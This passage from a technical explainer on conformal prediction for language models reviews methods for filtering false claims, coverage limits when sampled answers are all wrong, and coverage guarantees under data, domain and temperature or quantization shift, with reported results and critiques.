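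A single cut-off can also be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. To correct this, Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network to predict a suitable cut-off from the prompt, then calibrate on separate data so that the overall guarantee still holds. They tested the method on 300 generated texts in each of eight categories, such as biographies, cities and films, with a target of 80%:

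| Model | Cut-off | Coverage in the worst and best category | Claims kept per text | True claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | single | 73.3% and 85.6% | 3.66 | 82.2% |
| Mistral 7B | adaptive | 79.0% and 81.5% | 3.73 | 82.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | single | 65.1% and 87.7% | 4.64 | 81.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | adaptive | 77.7% and 81.4% | 4.82 | 80.7% |

The adaptive cut-off evened out the coverage but saved hardly any text. Both methods deleted about four in five true claims, and roughly one in five filtered texts still contained a false claim. The uncertainty scores are the weak point. For Mistral, the best of them reached 0.36 on a measure of how well it identifies false claims, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.19, roughly the share of claims that were false. Filtering would remove less text if the model made fewer errors or its uncertainty scores identified them more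 accurately.

Deleting claims one by one causes a further problem in mathematics, because a later step may rely on a deleted one. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a graph of which steps depend on which. Their method keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. It reached 90% factuality under this stricter standard while retaining at least 80% of the claims.

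Stricter targets require deleting far more claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, applied the same graph method to 202 competition problems that GPT-5-mini had solved, with an average of 7.3 claims per solution. At a 97% target, the method kept only 0.73 claims per problem. Their own version learns to score claims from features such as a claim's position in the graph. It kept 1.76 claims per problem, though its coverage fell up to half a percentage point short of the target. Since 81% of the solutions had no errors, an 80% target would have required no deletions. Strict targets are also hard to calibrate on this data, because only about 38 solutions contained errors.

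In one of their examples, a solution with twelve correct claims used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model seldom used when it solved the problem again. The original scoring relies on how often a claim recurs, so it deleted all twelve, while the learned scoring kept nine.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that on one question-answering dataset the graph method kept an average of 17% of the steps, and often none. Their system checks the reasoning as the model produces it and stops when an uncertainty score crosses the calibrated threshold. They also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output includes every correct step, but this lets some false ones through. The method requires the score to rise with every added step. A length penalty can ensure this, but the penalty needed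 is too hard to compute exactly, so they choose it from the calibration data.

### When none of the samples is right

Methods that select from sampled answers cannot cover a question when none of the samples is right. If this happens for 15% of questions, even returning every sample would cover only 85%, so no threshold can reach 90% coverage. Campos and colleagues list the effect of finite sampling as an open question, and later papers have measured it.

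Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, respond by working out in advance which coverage targets are possible. They count the calibration questions for which all 20 samples are wrong and divide by n + 1 to get a minimum risk level. They promise coverage only if α is at least that high. Their calibration rule actually needs α to be 1/(n+1) higher, a negligible difference with the 2,000 calibration questions they used. In tests on six datasets with five models, coverage typically fell short when α was below the minimum and met the target when it was above. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns.

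*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how low the ceiling on coverage can be. Azizi drew fifty answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B produced the right answer at least once for only 36.7% of the test questions, and coverage was also 36.7%. On the easier TriviaQA, both figures were 81.1%. Across all six datasets, switching from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B raised the share of questions with a right answer among the samples only slightly, from 61.1% to 66.0%.

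Azizi's remedy is to predict from the question alone whether the right answer will appear among the samples, and to calibrate only on questions where the prediction is yes. If the prediction is wrong for a share ρ of those questions, coverage on them lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, or between 70% and 80% when α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. In the experiments, average coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. The selection identifies questions on which the sets are more reliable, but it doesn't restore the 90% guarantee.

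Noorani and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding one more label, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes this label always covers the truth but gives the user very little information, so they aim to use it rarely. They decide when it is needed by estimating the chance that the right answer is still unseen. The classical Good–Turing estimate uses the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If ten samples give "Paris" seven times, "Lyon" twice and "Nice" once, the estimated chance that the next sample is something new is one in ten.

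That estimate is about what the model would produce next, which may have little to do with the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets an estimate of zero. In Azizi's comparison, the Good–Turing estimate was barely better than chance at detecting questions for which no sampled answer was right. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a detector trained for the purpose scored 0.78. With Noorani and colleagues' calibration step, coverage reached 98.7%, but 84.8% of the sets included the extra label. With the trained detector, coverage was 92.4%, and the extra label appeared in 45.9% of the sets.

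The limit also applies to methods that adjust to the difficulty of the prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) sets a looser threshold for harder prompts, which in simulations brought coverage close to the target at every level of difficulty. But a looser threshold can only admit more of the sampled answers, so it doesn't help when none of them is right.

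### Who decides what is correct

In classification, predictions are easy to check because the calibration set records the right label. With free text, a person or a program has to judge whether "in the spring of 1912" matches "April 1912", and the guarantee applies to correctness as judged in this way.

Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if a language model rates its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or higher. When they repeated their tests on the same models with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, the minimum achievable risk changed each time. Here, 90% coverage means that 90% of sets contain a sufficiently similar answer. That answer may still be wrong, because two sentences that differ only in a date or a "not" can be very similar.

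If we know how often labels are wrong, we can easily bound their effect on the guarantee. Suppose the labelling process accepts a false answer as the best one in the set for 5% of questions. A 90% guarantee based on the labels then guarantees a true answer in the set only 85% of the time. Errors accumulate in long answers, since one false claim makes the whole text wrong. If a filtered text keeps four claims and each has a 2% chance of being false but labelled true, up to 8% of texts could contain an error that was not counted in calibration.

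The opposite mistake, marking a true claim as false, doesn't break the guarantee but makes the filter delete more than it needs to. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their claims and found that most of its disagreements with human judges were of this kind. But they checked only 40 claims, which is too few to rule out a 5% rate of marking false claims as true.

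## Token-by-token generation and shifting data

The methods for whole answers treat each prompt, together with its answers, as one example. Prompts can be exchangeable even when tokens are not, so these methods avoid the second obstacle that Campos and colleagues name, the dependence of each token on those before it. This dependence remains a problem for methods that build a prediction set for every token. For example, "York" is likely after "New" and unlikely almost anywhere else, so shuffling the tokens changes their joint probability. One wrong word can also put the model in a context unlike any in the calibration texts.

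Exchangeability can also fail across whole prompts. A hospital might calibrate a system on last year's reports and then use it during an outbreak of a new disease. The standard guarantee would not apply then, even if the new reports differed only slightly from the old ones.

### A guarantee that weakens gradually

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, proved a guarantee that holds for any data and weakens as the data move away from exchangeability. The user gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for examples that should resemble the new case. Then

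coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ)

where:

- Z is the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new case, each with its correct answer.
- Zⁱ is the same sequence after example i and the new case have traded places.
- d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1.
- w̃ᵢ is the normalized weight, wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ). The extra 1 is the weight of the new case.
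- Σ adds up the terms for all n calibration examples.

The weights also change the threshold, which becomes the smallest score q for which the normalized weights of the examples scoring q or less add up to at least 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. When the data are exchangeable, swapping examples doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds.

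Suppose α = 0.1 and there are 100 calibration examples, 50 recent ones at distance 0.01 and 50 older ones at distance 0.09. With equal weights of 1, the penalty is (50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.09)/101, or about 5.0 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is about 85.0%. Cutting the weight of the older half to 0.1 reduces the penalty to (50 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.09)/56, or about 1.7 points, and raises the guaranteed coverage to about 88.3%.

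The weights can't be too small, though. If they add up to W, the calibration examples have only W/(W + 1) of the normalized weight. When W is below 9, this share is less than 90%, so no score meets the condition and the set must contain every possible answer. This is the same limit as the earlier rule that a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples.

The bound describes the worst case. A shift towards easier inputs would raise coverage, but the formula would still subtract a penalty.

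*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from coverage to other losses. If a loss lies between A and B and never rises as the sets grow, its expected value is at most α + (B − A) × Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ). Three of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the survey.

They tested the method on a synthetic stream of 2,000 examples in which the rule linking inputs to labels drifted slowly. The loss was the share of correct labels missing from the prediction set, with a target of 0.2, and each calibration example's weight shrank by 1% per time step. The average loss was 0.182, against 0.225 for standard conformal risk control. Without drift, the figures were 0.181 and 0.191, so drift doesn't explain roughly a quarter of the gap. That part probably comes from the weights, which add up to only about 50 and so make the formula's safety margin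 larger.

Farinhas and colleagues ran their language experiment on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They gave more weight to calibration questions whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were close to the new question's. The sets averaged 23.0 answers, against 24.6 for the standard method, at the same risk of about 0.30. But they split the questions at random, which makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable, so the experiment shows that weighting can make sets slightly smaller and does not test whether it helps when the questions change.

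### From nucleus sampling to nearest neighbours

A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Drawing from the whole vocabulary occasionally produces a very unlikely word that makes the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and co-workers introduced in 2020, draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value p. If p is 0.9 and the model assigns "mat" 0.50, "rug" 0.30, "sofa" 0.15 and everything else 0.05, the set is "mat", "rug" and "sofa".

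The set of words that nucleus sampling draws from at p = 0.9 looks like a 90% prediction set, but it contains the actual next word 90% of the time only if the model's probabilities are right. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) found that OPT, a family of open language models, was overconfident. To correct this, they group contexts by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, and use conformal prediction to find a suitable p for each group. They also found that calibration got moderately worse as the models grew, though the survey reports only that it didn't improve.

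Separate thresholds for each group don't make the tokens exchangeable. Ravfogel and colleagues argued that the dependence between tokens should cost little coverage, citing a theorem for data whose dependence fades with distance. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, object that nobody had tested this argument on text, and that contexts with similar entropy may have nothing else in common. Their own method computes a new threshold for every token from similar contexts:

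1. Run the model over calibration texts, giving it the correct preceding tokens at each position. Store the model's hidden state there (the internal vector from which it predicts the next token).
2. Store a non-conformity score with each state. The score is the total probability of the tokens down to and including the correct one, ranked from most to least likely.
3. When generating a new token, find the 100 stored states nearest to the current one.
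4. Weight each neighbour by exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance and τ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Compute the weighted threshold, keep the top-ranked tokens up to it, and draw the next token from them.

If the 100 weights add up to 40, for example, the threshold is the smallest score at which the neighbours' cumulative weight reaches 0.9 × 41 = 36.9. If they add up to less than 9, the prediction set is the whole vocabulary.

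Ulmer and colleagues tested two sizes of the translation model M2M100 and two of OPT, with a 90% target. The table gives coverage, followed by the average set size as a share of the vocabulary:

| Task | Model size | Nucleus | Conformal nucleus | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 400M | 92.1%, 0.48 | 99.5%, 0.94 | 83.3%, 0.17 |
| German to English | 1.2B | 83.4%, 0.38 | 99.9%, 0.99 | 88.7%, 0.25 |
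| Japanese to English | 400M | 92.6%, 0.54 | 99.5%, 0.96 | 84.7%, 0.18 |
| Japanese to English | 1.2B | 79.6%, 0.42 | over 99.9%, 0.99 | 89.0%, 0.30 |
| Language modelling | 350M | 89.1%, 0.05 | 99.1%, 0.90 | 94.3%, 0.17 |
| Language modelling | 1.3B | 89.5%, 0.05 | 99.1%, 0.88 | 95.4%, 0.20 |

According to Campos and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour method gives smaller sets than earlier approaches "while maintaining the desired coverage level" in both translation and language modelling. The figures from Ulmer and colleagues, who tested the method, contradict this for translation. Only one of their twelve translation results, which span three distance measures, reached the 90% target, and most were between 83% and 89%. They report misses of up to 8 points and could not raise coverage further without making the sets very large. For language modelling, coverage was above the target, at 94%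 to 97%, but the sets were at least three times as large as those of plain nucleus sampling.

The method still has advantages. With the larger translation model, it had higher coverage than nucleus sampling and smaller sets. Its coverage in translation was also more even across sets of different sizes. In the worst size group, coverage was 60% to 76%, against 0% to 41% for nucleus sampling. When the researchers added noise to the models' internal states, the sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target.

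Even so, the sets are large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a set containing 17% of the vocabulary has 8,500 tokens. That is far too many to show a translator as suggestions, which is one of the uses described in the paper.

The generated text barely changed either. For the smaller German–English model, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 27.65 with nearest neighbours and 27.63 with nucleus sampling. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations instead of sampling, scored 28.53. The two sampling methods likely scored so closely in part because the translation runs used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power. A token twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely, so it makes little difference which less likely tokens are in the set. But the two methods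 also nearly tied on open-ended text. With the smaller OPT model, they scored 0.92 and 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing.

The theory also has gaps. These weights depend on the data, because they reflect how close each stored state is to the current one, but the basic theorem requires weights fixed in advance. Farinhas and colleagues describe a version for data-dependent weights, but it measures the distances after taking the weights into account, so they can be above zero even for exchangeable data. For instance, if example 5 has a low weight because it is far from the new case, swapping the two produces a sequence that no longer fits the weights.

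Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage by feeding the model a reference text and checking whether each set contained the next reference token. This doesn't measure coverage in free generation, because once the model's own text departs from the reference, there is no correct next token to check. Even when a set contains the reference token, the sampled sentence may be false. Ulmer and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security", since the guarantee is an average and coverage can fail under a shift in the data or for particular groups. Their 2024 results also come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger systems now in use.

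### New subjects

Campos and colleagues left three problems open. The distances in the bound are hard to estimate, there is no good general strategy for choosing the weights, and it was unclear how existing methods for shifting data would apply to language.

The first problem is especially hard for text. Two samples of long documents from the same source would hardly ever share a document, so a direct comparison of frequencies would suggest a distance close to 1 even though the true distance is zero. The distance also depends on the correct answers to new inputs, which nobody knows yet. Farinhas and colleagues had proposed weights that fall exponentially with distance, but calculating them requires the same unknown distances. This is practical only with a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the data can drift per time step.

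Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose the weights from the prompts alone in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025. They collect unlabelled prompts from the new subject, embed all the prompts, and train a classifier to tell the new prompts from the calibration prompts. A calibration prompt that resembles the new ones gets a high weight. With equal numbers of both kinds, a calibration prompt rated 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one rated 20% likely gets 0.25.

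An older method for handling changed inputs also computes a weight for the new prompt. When the new prompt's subject is very different from those of the calibration prompts, that weight can be so large that the prediction set must contain every answer. Lin and colleagues replace it with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. Dividing all the weights by that maximum gives the weighted threshold of Barber and colleagues, so with a 90% target, the divided calibration weights must still add up to at least 9 for the set to exclude any answer.

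They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs per model. With standard conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls rarer, though it didn't eliminate them. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

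Coverage rose most where the standard method's coverage was lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that their method adapts to the shift instead of enlarging every set. But enlarging every set would produce some of the same pattern, because coverage already near 100% has little room to rise. They compared the two methods only at the same target, and a better test would have run the standard method at a target strict enough to give sets of the same average size as theirs.

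Their theorem allows weights that depend on the data, as long as they don't use the new answers. It still subtracts a total variation distance, now between sequences of scores. They show that this distance is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but a team can't verify that condition without labelled examples from the new subject. The method therefore makes progress on the second and third open problems but leaves the first unsolved.

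### New settings for the same model

Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization after calibration. Lowering the temperature makes a model's probabilities sharper, and raising it makes them flatter. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Operators may change the quantization to meet limits on memory or throughput, while the temperature can vary with system defaults, serving policies or users' settings.

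Changing the temperature can remove the right answer from a prediction set without changing how the model ranks the answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the calibrated threshold admits any answer with a probability of at least 0.25. The set contains the first two answers. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the set no longer includes the second answer, even if it is correct.

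The audit covered eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters and twelve configurations, which combined three quantization modes with four temperatures. In the main test, the models ran at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit quantization, and the target coverage was 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with up to ten options per question, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same configuration. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used one of the other eleven configurations, and fell to 50.8% with the worst of them.

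The drop in coverage varied a lot between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, average coverage fell from 91.2% to 82.7%. On DBPedia-14, where models sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, it fell only from 90.1% to 86.3%. Individual models there ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%, so a mismatch can also push coverage above the target.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause the problem. However, their main comparisons don't separate the two effects, because they fix the temperature or the quantization of the model in use but average over calibration configurations that differ in both.

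The simplest of their remedies calibrates separately for each configuration and uses the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage for every configuration on the list, provided that the questions themselves are exchangeable. A more elaborate version first uses the model's probabilities to narrow down which configurations could have produced them. It reserves half of the permitted error rate for mistakes at that step, so its thresholds have to be stricter. These are the averages over the eight models on MMLU-Pro:

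| Calibration | Coverage | Options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | 90% | 7.1 |
| One of the other eleven | 64% | 4.0 |
| All configurations pooled | 69% | 4.4 |
| Largest threshold | 92% | 7.5 |
| Narrowed list of configurations | 97% | 8.6 |

The largest threshold makes the sets only 0.4 options larger here than matched calibration does, partly because the sharp probabilities at temperature 0.5 already require a high threshold. At a higher temperature, more options would pass the same threshold. On DBPedia-14, the increase was already larger for one model, Gemma-2-2B, whose sets grew from 3.5 classes to 6.0, and to 10.8 of the 14 with the narrowed list.

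A team that controls its own model can instead recalibrate whenever it changes a setting, which keeps the sets as small as the model allows. Recalibrating is harder for users who treat a model as a black box, because the provider may change the temperature or quantization without telling them.
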